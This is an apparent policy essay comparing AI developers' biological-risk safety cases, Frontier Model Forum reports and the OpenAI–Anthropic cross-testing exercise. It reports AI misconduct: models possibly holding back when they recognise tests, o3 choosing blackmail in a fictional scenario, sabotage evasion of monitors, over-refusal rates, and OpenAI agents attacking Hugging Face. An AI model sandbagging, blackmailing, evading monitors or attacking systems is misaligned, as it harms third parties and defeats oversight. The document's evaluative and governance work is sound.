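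Carmakers have less of this trouble because an international standard, ISO 26262, defines the safety levels they use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) suggest that frontier AI could use an equivalent, but note that safety engineers have long had reservations about such levels. Google DeepMind has a third set of labels, called Critical Capability Levels. Three developers make three pairs of vocabularies to translate between, and six would make fifteen, which is a good reason for the Frontier Model Forum to work on shared terms for thresholds.

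### Scores on shared and private tests

The best common evidence comes from outside both companies. SecureBio tests models for biological misuse, sometimes before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model's score as about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions drawn from research and laboratory work, compared with a baseline of 21.6% for human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra are together at the top of SecureBio's chart, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra is about three points lower.

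The results in this row can be compared directly because the same tester used the same questions and the same human group. They also support the rough match between the labels, since two models with similar scores were placed in similar categories.

Getting from the score to the safety claim takes several more steps. The humans in the baseline had PhD-level training, whereas High and CB-1 concern novices. The score shows that the model answers these questions much better than a typical expert, but finding out whether a novice with the model could do the laboratory work would require a trial with novices. The scores also leave out questions that a model refused to answer. That is reasonable for measuring knowledge, but if a model refuses the most dangerous questions and those are also the hardest, its score comes from an easier set. SecureBio says that the scores don't describe the help available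 to ordinary users, who face the full safeguards.

Neither company decides whether a model has reached a threshold from a test score alone. OpenAI says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score on them doesn't establish that it has. It makes the final decision by a "holistic judgment". Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, across its tests. It said it withheld the CB-2 label because Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1, and those weaknesses limit how well it can stand in for scarce experts.

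That reason is more useful to reviewers than another percentage because they can question it. They could ask how many disqualifying weaknesses there were, since "several" doesn't rule out that Opus 5.5 improved on the others. They could also ask whether any one of these weaknesses would be enough to keep a model out of CB-2, or whether Anthropic needs to see a certain number.

The companies' own tests are much harder to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate groups of tests for High and Critical biological capability, and a third group for information only. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, highlights an exploratory test called Bio-Probe. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, described each experiment to the model, and asked for the probability that it would support a given hypothesis. Because the results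 were unpublished, they are unlikely to be in the model's training data, but Anthropic also can't run the test on Claude. In EUREKA-Bench, another of OpenAI's internal tests, the model has to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, which are graded separately for accuracy and novelty. Two companies could probably agree on how to grade accuracy, but agreeing on how to grade novelty would be harder.

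An outsider trusted by both sides could hold a private test like Bio-Probe and run it on every developer's models. Without such an outsider, each company mostly compares its new models with its old ones. thezvi reads the GPT-6.2 results as slightly down on the tests for High and slightly up on those for Critical, and tentatively doubts that the model deserves the Critical label. A trend like this is little help in comparing OpenAI's model with Anthropic's.

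### The safeguards behind the claim

Once a model reaches High or CB-1, its developer can no longer argue that the model is not capable enough to help with known weapons, so the safety argument depends on safeguards. Developers usually combine several, such as training the model to refuse and adding classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content.

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. OpenAI said it had given GPT-6.2 its strongest safeguards yet. Nobody can rank the two companies' safeguards from these descriptions, because each company compares its safeguards only with those on its own other models.

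SecureBio gave a more useful account by testing versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different layers of safeguards switched off. One of its benchmarks measures whether a model will help someone get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With all safeguards on, the model refused every request. With the classifiers off, OpenAI's earlier pre-release models had refused every request, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused them all.

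This matters because an attacker might trick the classifiers, and OpenAI might turn them off for customers it trusts. A reader who knew only that the finished product refused everything would not have known that one of the two layers had nearly disappeared. However, the same benchmark exposed the problem and confirmed the repair, so the result doesn't show how the updated model would respond to a related request that isn't in the benchmark.

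The safeguards also depend on the customer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents Fable and Mythos as one model with different safeguards. Anybody can use Fable, while Mythos is for people in trusted-access programmes, including some in the life sciences. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access among that model's safeguards. Giving a model to a vetted virologist requires a different safety argument from giving it to the public, so reviewers have to compare arguments about particular versions offered to particular people.

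### The two accounts side by side

The conclusions of safety arguments are among the hardest parts to compare. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gave would-be attackers "limited" extra help, and it admitted some uncertainty. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". Neither statement includes a probability, so the wording could be the same even if Anthropic meant a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster per year and OpenAI meant one in a million.

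The thresholds for the size of the disaster are clearer, but they also differ. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, and it states that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues starts at 1,000 deaths. OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from these weapons, so it may have the missing numbers internally.

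| What to compare | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Can we compare it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold reached | CB-1: help with known weapons for people with basic training | High: help with known threats for novices, measured against 2021 tools | After translation |
| Next threshold | CB-2: new weapons | Critical: new threats, or a regulated agent made with no human involved | Only partly, because the second route to Critical has no clear match |
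| Top-level claim | extra help is "limited" (wording for Sonnet 5) | safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks (wording for GPT-5.6) | No, because neither gives an amount |
| Shared virology test | level with GPT-6.2 Astra on SecureBio's chart | about 61% | Directly |
| Human comparison group | experts, 21.6% | the same experts | Directly, but both thresholds concern novices |
| The company's own tests | a portfolio, judged against Mythos 5.1 | separate groups for High and Critical | No, unless somebody runs both sets on both models |
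| Safeguards | the same as Fable 5.1's | the company's strongest yet | By type, but not by strength |
| Doubts admitted | some weaknesses persist, others may not | tests may understate what the model can do | After translation |
| Release decision | released with expanded biological safeguards | released with classifiers and trained refusals | Directly |

The rows that can be compared directly are mostly facts about what the company released and how its model performed on someone else's test. Rows that require a shared account of reasoning are not directly comparable.

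### Writing both arguments in one notation

Safety engineers have notations that help with comparing safety arguments. The simplest labels each part of a safety case as a claim, an argument or evidence, and breaks large claims into smaller ones until each rests on something checkable. Goal Structuring Notation does much the same with boxes and arrows. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in that form.

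A *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail. It may be a reason to think that the claim is false, that the evidence is unreliable, or that the evidence doesn't support the claim even if it is reliable. If the author lists the defeaters, including the ones they can't answer, reviewers can see which parts of the argument to challenge.

The main arguments for the two models would look roughly like this:

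| | Anthropic, on new weapons | OpenAI, on known weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Opus 5.5 can't replace the experts needed to make a new weapon | a novice can't get useful help from the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Argument | replacing an expert takes certain skills, and the model lacks some of them | classifiers block dangerous requests, and the model refuses if they fail |
| Evidence | the model still has several of Mythos 5.1's disqualifying weaknesses | in SecureBio's benchmark, the updated model refused everything with or without classifiers |
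| Possible defeater | the attacker already has the skills that the model lacks | the attacker finds a request that gets past both layers |

Set out like this, the two arguments clearly make different claims. Anthropic argues that its model is unable to do something, and OpenAI argues that its safeguards work. This difference is easy to miss in two long system cards that are organised differently. A fair comparison would put Anthropic's reasons for saying its model doesn't reach CB-2 next to OpenAI's reasons for saying its model doesn't reach Critical, and then compare the two companies' safeguards separately.

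The notation would also let a reviewer put the same defeater to both companies. A model that recognises a test might hold back, and the developer would then wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability being tested. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, and thezvi worries about this possibility particularly in the biology results. Each company could say what evidence it would expect if its model were holding back, and whether it looked for that evidence.

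Notation can help reviewers catch simple mistakes. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI safety cases in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Because the template was laid out in boxes, they could point to the exact location of the gap, which might have gone unnoticed in ordinary prose.

A shared notation can't supply evidence that a company has withheld, determine how much risk two companies should accept, or show that the list of defeaters is complete. A neat diagram may even make a weak argument more persuasive, a version of the old complaint about false assurance. The field also hasn't settled on a notation yet. Feakins and colleagues discuss a list of open problems in AI safety cases that still includes the choice of notation and of the top-level goal.

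### Do AI safety cases depart from established practice?

People who brought safety cases to frontier AI justified them by their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, argue that this record no longer supports using safety cases for AI if their proponents abandon the methods that made them work in those industries.

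Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that work on AI safety cases starts too late. In the older industries, a safety case begins with the design of a system and continues until the system is retired. Researchers working on AI safety cases mostly start with a finished model and ask whether it is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout their development, with tests such as firing birds into an engine forming only one part of the argument. They object to resting the case for an AI model on the developer's failure to find a problem at the end of development.

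They give a short example about chemical and biological weapons. A model can help with such weapons partly because its training data included relevant material. The developer can't remove the danger completely at that scale, so it trains the model to refuse. That training is imperfect, so the developer adds another method. Some risk remains, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or reduce it further. British practice requires the owner to reduce risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. The developer records each step as part of the safety case.

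Feakins and colleagues warn that without such a record, a safety case can turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. They also ask who decides which harms count. An influential early paper on AI safety cases covered only catastrophes with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and Feakins and colleagues ask whether a known fault becomes a hazard only when its expected damage reaches that size.

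The complaint about timing is a fair criticism of much of the literature, but Feakins and colleagues conclude too much from it. Buhl and colleagues said in 2024 that some safety cases begin before development, and that they used release only as their main example. They also gave reasons for safety cases that don't depend on aviation. The main one, that an explicit argument makes mistakes in a risk assessment easier to find, would hold even if no other industry had ever used safety cases.

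Engineers also know far more about why a design choice makes an engine safer than AI developers know about how training shapes a model. A developer may therefore have to rely on tests at the end, but if it doesn't understand its model, it has reason to distrust those tests too. The York example also doesn't estimate how much risk each step removes, and the top-level goal in its diagram is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", with no probability attached. Two developers could both complete the diagram, and a reviewer could still be unable to tell which had done better.

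Practice may be moving in the direction Feakins and colleagues want. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It links the changes to an incident in July 2026, when its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The reviews use evidence from training as well as from final tests, which answers part of the complaint. How much a reviewer could learn from the safety cases depends on what OpenAI lets the reviewer read.

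Evidence about how the models were trained would help a comparison a lot. Suppose that Alder and Birch, the other invented developer, report equally low scores on a pathogen test. Alder filtered dangerous material out of its training data, while Birch trained its model to refuse. An attacker who gets around refusals might then be able to get help with pathogens from Birch's model but not from Alder's. But training details are what developers least want their rivals to see.

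### The least a developer would have to disclose

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, should ask more of authors whose papers claim that a model is safe. They separate descriptive claims, such as a test score, from normative ones, such as "below the threshold". They say the normative claims matter most and come with the least evidence. When a developer reports that outside testers found the model gave no dangerous help with weapons, a reader needs the testing protocol, the scope of the tests, the threshold, and the reason for choosing that threshold. They find that developers almost never publish the protocol or the reason.

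For the chemical and biological claim, a reviewer could compare reasons as well as conclusions if each developer disclosed the following:

1. **The danger.** Who might the model help, with what kind of weapon, at which stages, and compared with which tools? Why did the developer draw the line there?
2. **The accepted risk.** How likely may a disaster of a stated size be, and who in the company accepted that? A range would do.
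3. **The steps of the argument.** How do the results lead to the conclusion, and what result would have changed the decision?
4. **The conditions of each test.** Which version of the model did the developer test, with which safeguards on? How hard did the testers try, what training and time did any human group have, and how did the scoring treat refusals?
5. **The safeguards, layer by layer.** What happens when one fails, and which customers can use the model without it?
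6. **The doubts.** Which defeaters did the developer consider, which remain open, and when does the conclusion lapse?

Most of this could be public without helping an attacker, except for the exact test questions, the detailed protocols and the ways testers got past safeguards. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that authors show such material to approved reviewers in confidence and publish a summary of the methods and results, with reasons for anything they withhold. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that confidential access can fit a release schedule. SecureBio gained access on 26 October 2026, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch.

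Vishwarupe and colleagues would let a developer mention evidence that it won't show even in confidence, but only as background. The developer could not use it to claim that a model is below a threshold or safe enough to release. Their example is a live test of whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the rule would most affect the claim that Anthropic and OpenAI make here. The rule may be too strict for a company that must decide on a release before a qualified reviewer is available, but it is about right for peer review, which needs a reviewer with access to the evidence anyway.

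Developers may already have written much of the material on the list. OpenAI says that it documents why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. This is close to a safety case that includes its defeaters. If Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep similar records, a reviewer could start by asking for them.

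## What does the Frontier Model Forum pool?

Developers that want to compare their safety records with their rivals' can already do so through the Frontier Model Forum. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *The AI Security Landscape*, its executive director's testimony to Congress in June 2026, lists the same six. The Forum's reports explain methods well but give much less detail about what each firm does.

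### Who belongs, who pays and who writes

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, a firm must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a track record of safety, and clearly intend to contribute in order to join. It demonstrates the track record through documents, review processes and research. The report contains nothing about later checks, so the Forum may judge a member's safety work only at admission.

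When the Frontier Model Forum introduced its series of technical reports in April 2025, it counted twelve developers with published safety frameworks. Half of them, including xAI, Nvidia and Cohere, were not members of the Forum.

Each Forum member has one seat on the board, and four of the six directors have "policy" or "affairs" in their job titles. The Forum also sends comments to American agencies on proposed policies. It is closer to policy work than INPO, the nuclear operators' body, which avoids campaigning for its industry, though that doesn't make the Forum a lobby.

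The Forum calls itself "industry-supported" and reported revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, but did not say how much each firm paid. That budget can pay for a small staff but not for teams of inspectors. The four founding members and several philanthropic donors also set up a separate $12 million AI Safety Fund, which the Forum now manages. One of the Fund's grants supported the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test, on which SecureBio compared Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. That grant may be the Forum's most useful contribution to comparison so far, since few other results for those two models can be compared directly.

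The Frontier Model Forum's working groups supply most of the material for its publications. The biology group brings together specialists from inside and outside the member firms. The Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* promises "careful review" before publication, and its *AI-Cyber Workstream* explains that some details could help attackers. The publications often report agreement. For example, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) presents an "emerging industry consensus" drawn from expert discussions. A text written this way will tend to contain what all the participants could accept.

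### What the technical reports explain

Between April 2025 and February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published five technical reports on putting safety frameworks into practice. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three ways to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities. Suppose Alder, one of the two invented developers, has just trained a new model. Alder can start with a *relative* assessment, which compares the model's scores with an older model's. If the new model is weaker than one Alder has already judged safe without safeguards, Alder can stop there.

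If the new model is stronger, Alder can run a *bottleneck* assessment of whether the model helps with a step that experts think stops most attackers, such as laboratory technique. If it does, Alder may move on to a *threat simulation*, in which novices attempt a safe imitation of much of the attack, some with the model and some without. A relative assessment takes days and a bottleneck assessment up to a couple of weeks. Threat simulations need so many resources that the Forum doubts they are feasible for every model.

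The Forum acknowledges that each method can mislead. Benchmark scores are often only indirectly connected to real harm. Experts may choose the wrong bottleneck, or an attacker may combine two models that would each fail alone. A simulation may find no effect only because it had too few participants.

These distinctions would help a reviewer. Anthropic's argument that Opus 5.5 doesn't reach CB-2, the company's higher weapons threshold, combines a relative assessment against Mythos 5.1 with a claim that the model still lacks expert skills that are bottlenecks. The reviewer could separately ask whether Anthropic was right about Mythos 5.1 and whether those skills really are bottlenecks.

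The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes how developers can limit what a model knows, train it to refuse harmful requests, detect and block misuse, control who gets access, or help outsiders defend themselves. The Forum also lists weaknesses in these safeguards. For example, filtering dangerous material out of the training data doesn't help much if a user can supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. The Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) explains how outsiders can check a developer's own tests, run different ones, or lend expertise that the developer lacks.

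Both reports mention safety cases. In the mitigations report, the Forum says that some developers have begun to document their safeguards in a way inspired by safety cases, and gives Anthropic's report on Claude 4 as an example. In that report, Anthropic explained its safeguards, why it thought the remaining risk was low enough, and what it would have to do to keep it that way.

In its report on third-party assessments, the Forum describes how a reviewer might examine a safety case and which errors to look for, such as treating a failure to find danger as proof of safety or assuming that attackers won't manage simple tricks. The advice is sound, but the Forum doesn't apply it to a real safety case.

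The Frontier Model Forum appears not to have published a comparison of different developers' safety cases. Its *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports in September 2026, and none had safety cases in its title.

### Which firm does what?

Peers can learn more from a comparison that identifies the firms, explains where they disagree and admits what went wrong. Three of the technical reports differ a good deal on this:

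| | Capability assessments | Risk taxonomy and thresholds | Third-party assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practices credited to named firms | Rarely; mostly "some developers", with a few published examples | Yes, for all six members | Rarely; mostly "developers" |
| Disagreements | Methods vary, but not who prefers which | Yes, on what to measure risk against | Members "often differ", but not how |
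| A named firm's failure | None | None | None |
| One firm's practice called better | No, though some methods count as more realistic | No | No |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) is the most informative of these because the Forum quotes each member's published framework. The members disagree about the baseline, which can be static (what people could do at a fixed date) or marginal (what they can do now with whatever tools are available).

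In mid-2025 Anthropic judged a model's abilities before safeguards against a fixed 2023 baseline. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon asked what the model added beyond existing tools, and Microsoft and Meta explicitly counted other AI models among those tools. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had clauses that let them change their safeguards in response to what a competitor did.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a model passes. Under a marginal baseline, models that each add a little risk can all pass even as the risk adds up, which the Forum calls "risk creep". If five developers in turn each raised a novice's chance of carrying out an attack by a tenth of its previous level, the chance would end up about 60% higher than it started. A static baseline would reveal the rise, but it could also hold back a careful developer because of a danger its rivals had already created.

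The Forum doesn't choose between them and says that "resolving this baselining challenge remains an open question." As one possible approach, it suggests that developers could promise to be at least as strict as current practice across the industry, and share enough about their safeguards, publicly or privately, for the others to know what that practice is. This would resemble the rolling rules that Dorf and Sabel propose, because the minimum would change as the firms' practice changed.

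The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) also names all six members and lists their thresholds side by side. The Forum finds an emerging consensus on two kinds of danger: models that greatly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that can carry out a whole attack by themselves.

The thresholds themselves agree less than this suggests. Only Amazon's and Microsoft's entries specify the attacker's skill level, and Amazon's attacker has an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, which is more than a beginner would have. One of Meta's thresholds instead describes a result, an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. Google's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". The missing details may be elsewhere in the firms' frameworks, but the Forum concedes that words such as "significant"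 require each developer's own judgement, which may make reliable comparison harder. A note under the table says that it includes only thresholds "where there is consensus", so it is not a good source for identifying outliers.

The evidence members cite varies just as much. The Forum lists nine public benchmarks that members have cited for cyber risk, though it says the list is incomplete. The list names only one member for seven of them, and no more than three for any. SWE-bench Verified, one of the two cited by several members, tests whether a model can fix ordinary software problems. Even when developers use the same benchmark, they may give their models different tools and prompts, which the Forum says makes their results difficult to compare.

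Details of what went wrong, and where, are the hardest to find. The Forum writes that repeating a developer's tests "often reveals subtle but important issues", such as biased scoring, but gives no example. Another developer could look for biased scoring in its own tests, but it would learn more from knowing which test was biased, how large the error was and how somebody noticed it.

### What members share in private

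In March 2025 the member firms signed an agreement to share three kinds of information with one another. The first is vulnerabilities, such as tricks that get past a model's safeguards. The second is threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model. The third is "capabilities of concern", which include help with weapons, hacking and the ability to act autonomously.

In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum described the agreement as voluntary and said it had spent the year setting up the arrangements for it. The signatories are developers, but the Forum's mandate for sharing information also extends to governments and civil society, and its *Information Sharing* page mentions supporting wider collaboration over time. The page also lists a public brief from May 2026 on information sharing, incident reporting and incident response.

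In a footnote to his testimony, the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), distinguishes what the Forum puts on its website from the private channel it maintains for sharing information on capabilities, vulnerabilities and threat intelligence. Outsiders can see these categories but not the messages, so they can't tell whether members report their own mistakes or mostly pass on news about hackers.

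The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would have been a good test of the channel. Autonomy is one of the capabilities the agreement covers, so OpenAI could have used the channel to warn the other members. Outsiders can't check from the channel itself whether OpenAI did.

The channel could still be valuable. Dorf and Sabel's plan for dangerous products depends on producers comparing near misses and failed controls before anybody is hurt, and a trick that defeats a filter is that kind of information. But the three categories concern dangers, while a safety case is an argument about why the dangers are acceptably small. If Birch, the other invented developer, reported such a trick, Alder would learn that the filter had failed, but not necessarily why Birch had thought it was good enough.

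The Forum has outlined a way to share some material that is too sensitive to publish. In a March 2025 brief on biological tests, it proposed separating what developers should tell the public, what they should tell only trusted experts, and what they should keep to themselves. A peer reviewer would need access to much of the material meant for trusted experts, and probably to some of what developers would prefer to keep to themselves.

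### How the Forum does on the five conditions

The Frontier Model Forum's members partly share a goal. They largely agree on which dangers matter most, but not on how much risk to accept or what baseline to measure it against. The Forum has done more to make their accounts of safety comparable than to settle these differences, by defining terms and helping to pay for a common virology test.

The Forum does worse on the other three conditions. Its members employ some of the most competent reviewers available, but it describes no arrangement for them to read one another's files. The information-sharing agreement is voluntary, so private exchanges may be more frank than published work, but no firm is obliged to explain itself. The published work is descriptive comparison, and the Forum says that its account of members' practice describes current and emerging approaches "rather than prescribed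 standards". The Forum hopes to inform standards that others write, but it has no binding standard of its own to revise after a comparison.

### Does a common vocabulary have to come first?

The Forum could reply that peer review would be premature. When it introduced the technical reports, it argued that harmonising the way developers apply their frameworks "enables meaningful comparisons" between their assurances. This argument has some merit, because anyone comparing OpenAI's "High" with Anthropic's "CB-1" first has to work out how the two terms correspond, and two firms using "significant" in different senses could argue at length without learning much.

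But that doesn't mean comparison has to wait. In Sabel and Zeitlin's model, the first metrics are provisional, and people improve them through use. If the Forum's members compared two safety cases now, they would quickly find out which terms needed defining.

Harmonising can also go too far. Agreeing on how to *report* a test makes comparison easier, but if all developers agreed to run the same test and use the same safeguards, there would be less to compare, as when Dorf and Sabel's districts all raise the drinking age.

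Confidentiality has stronger arguments in its favour. Some details would help attackers, and INPO's experience suggests that people speak more frankly in private. But the Forum's public reports often remove more than secrecy requires, including differences between firms that peers could learn from. *Third-Party Assessments* is the clearest example. It says that the firms "often differ", which doesn't tell a member whom to ask about what.

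*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published with their o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro models. It used STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, and found that each report included useful details that the others left out. Because the comparison named the companies, a reader could ask Google why it had omitted something that Anthropic had published.

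The Forum could do the same with any published document without revealing secrets, as it already did for baselines. Members have good reasons to discuss failures and unpublished tests in private. But even in private, INPO's chief executives saw one another's grades by name, and the Forum's members could share as much with one another without making it public.

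## What does joint testing of models compare?

Joint testing and cross-testing compare how models behave, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's reports compare what developers say they do. In joint testing, two or more organisations run agreed tests on the same models. Government institutes have done this since 2024. In cross-testing, which OpenAI and Anthropic tried in 2025, developers test one another's models.

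These exercises can compare models, testing methods or safety arguments. Suppose a laboratory compares models from Alder and Birch, the two invented developers, by giving them the same pathogen questions. Alder's model scores 31% and Birch's scores 45%. If a second laboratory then tests Alder's model and gets 38%, the two laboratories have compared their testing methods, because the model hasn't changed. Someone who asks why Alder will sell any model that scores below 40%, while Birch sets its limit at 50%, is comparing safety arguments.

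The exercises described here compared models, methods or both. None of them compared safety arguments.

| Exercise | Models | Testing methods | Safety arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK institutes test OpenAI's o1, 2024 | one model | hardly, because each institute ran its own tests | no |
| OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models, 2025 | six models from two developers | partly, because each company ran its own tests on all six | no |
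| Government network's language exercise, 2025 | safeguards in different languages | yes | no |
| Government network's agent exercise, 2025 | four unnamed models in the main tests | yes, the main purpose | no |

### OpenAI and Anthropic swap models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models, and on their own for comparison. They published the results on the same day in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's findings, and OpenAI (2025) reports its own. The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the results are now mainly useful for learning about testing.

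The companies tested each other's models through the API, the commercial interface that customers' software uses. Each relaxed some of the safety filters outside its models, because the filters would have interrupted the tests. The results therefore describe the models, not products such as ChatGPT. Both companies said they were looking for what a model might do in difficult, artificial situations, not estimating how often it would do so in ordinary use.

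Anthropic tested for sycophancy (excessive agreement with users), whistleblowing, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to sabotage a task without a monitor detecting it. In much of this testing, an agent built on Claude played the user in long simulated conversations, and Claude then graded the transcripts, in most cases with the tested model's identity hidden. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

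OpenAI's tests covered whether a model follows its operator's instructions when a user tries to override them, whether it resists jailbreaks (tricks for getting forbidden content), whether it makes up facts, and whether it schemes, for example by lying about a task it couldn't finish.

Bowman and colleagues found that no model from either company was "egregiously misaligned". They judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models. They were more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which often gave detailed help with clearly harmful requests, usually without much persuasion. Every model except o3 struggled with sycophancy to some degree. In a fictional scenario that gave models an opportunity for blackmail, o3 chose blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenario for these two models, so their figures can't be compared with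 those for the other four.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at following their operator's instructions. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores on a test of keeping a password secret. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, so they made few errors. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers on one of the two tests, but it also invented more facts.

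OpenAI tested for scheming by running 13 scenarios 100 times each, and o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest scheming rates overall. OpenAI had developed nearly all these scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller reasoning models (models that work through a problem in text before they answer). The scenarios may therefore be less likely to reveal weaknesses specific to Claude.

Because each company ran its own tests on the same six models, a reader can also see where the results differ, such as on which company's models refuse too much. In Anthropic's simulated conversations, o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals, about 4%, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. On OpenAI's factual questions, the Claude models refused far more often than o3. Both results can be right because a model may be cautious about dangerous-looking requests and careless about facts such as birth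 dates, or the other way round. But a table with a single column for "refusals" would show opposite results depending on which company's tests it used.

Anthropic's own methods also gave conflicting results. In the long conversations, o3 was often better than the Claude models at refusing to help with misuse. Anthropic then used a second automated tester, which ran 50 investigations of each model and tended to use many short exchanges. With this tester, o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models.

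### How a grader can create a gap

OpenAI's jailbreak results contain the clearest example of a gap caused by the set-up. In one prompt, a fictional landlord who despised old people, babies and disabled people asked what to say to prospective tenants without appearing to break the law. Sonnet 4 refused to help him discriminate, and OpenAI's automatic grader counted this as a success. Opus 4 told him to apply lawful criteria, such as income and rental history, equally to everybody, and the grader counted this as a failure.

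OpenAI gave this pair as an example of grader error. Its researchers read many of the apparent failures and found that the grader often made mistakes when a model redirected a request instead of bluntly refusing it. These errors affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models. OpenAI concluded that they accounted for most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own o3 and o4-mini. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were still clearly easier to jailbreak after allowing for the errors.

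The way OpenAI calculated the score could make a few such errors look like a large difference. OpenAI scored each model on the tenth of the attempts that drew the replies graded most harmful. Suppose a tester makes 1,200 attempts on Alder's model, and the model resists all of them. The grader gets 95% of the replies right but marks the other 60 as completely harmful. All 60 errors land among the 120 worst replies, so Alder's score falls from 100% to 50%. Birch's model, which resists equally well but always refuses bluntly, still scores 100%.

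Anthropic's set-up caused a different problem, because Bowman and colleagues had designed the software that connected models to their tools around Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the tools in about 6% of all transcripts, often by writing that they would use a tool and then not using it. Bowman and colleagues thought their software was almost certainly the reason. In the sabotage test, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. They attributed this mostly to differences in how capable the models were under Anthropic's set-up, which did not preserve a model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next.

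Even making the conditions equal can distort a comparison. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", instructions that rank above the user's, and Claude had no equivalent. OpenAI left this message out when it tested whether a maths tutor could resist giving students the answer. With the message restored, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Leaving it out gave all the models the same conditions but made the test less like a real tutoring product built on GPT-4.1.

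These admissions are one of the better arguments for cross-testing, because an explanation that excuses a model's bad result is more credible from a rival than from the model's own developer. OpenAI's explanation of the grader errors favoured Claude, and Anthropic's explanation of the tool errors favoured OpenAI's models.

### Did either company change anything?

OpenAI said the exercise had confirmed the strength of its reasoning models and several of its research priorities. It also found that standard testing software would make future rounds easier, and thought independent evaluators such as the UK and US institutes could help with this. Bowman and colleagues said they had learned about limitations in Anthropic's models from OpenAI's results and found many ways to improve Anthropic's tests.

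OpenAI also said that GPT-5, launched in early August, brought improvements on sycophancy, invented facts and misuse. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 showed significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy. It had also changed its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models, in ways it expected to reduce sycophancy for many users.

None of this shows that the exercise caused the improvements. GPT-5 came out about a month after the testing ended, and OpenAI said it had already been working hard to reduce sycophancy. Neither company identified a safeguard, threshold or release decision that it had changed because of the other's findings. The exercise may have influenced later models, but outsiders can't tell how much.

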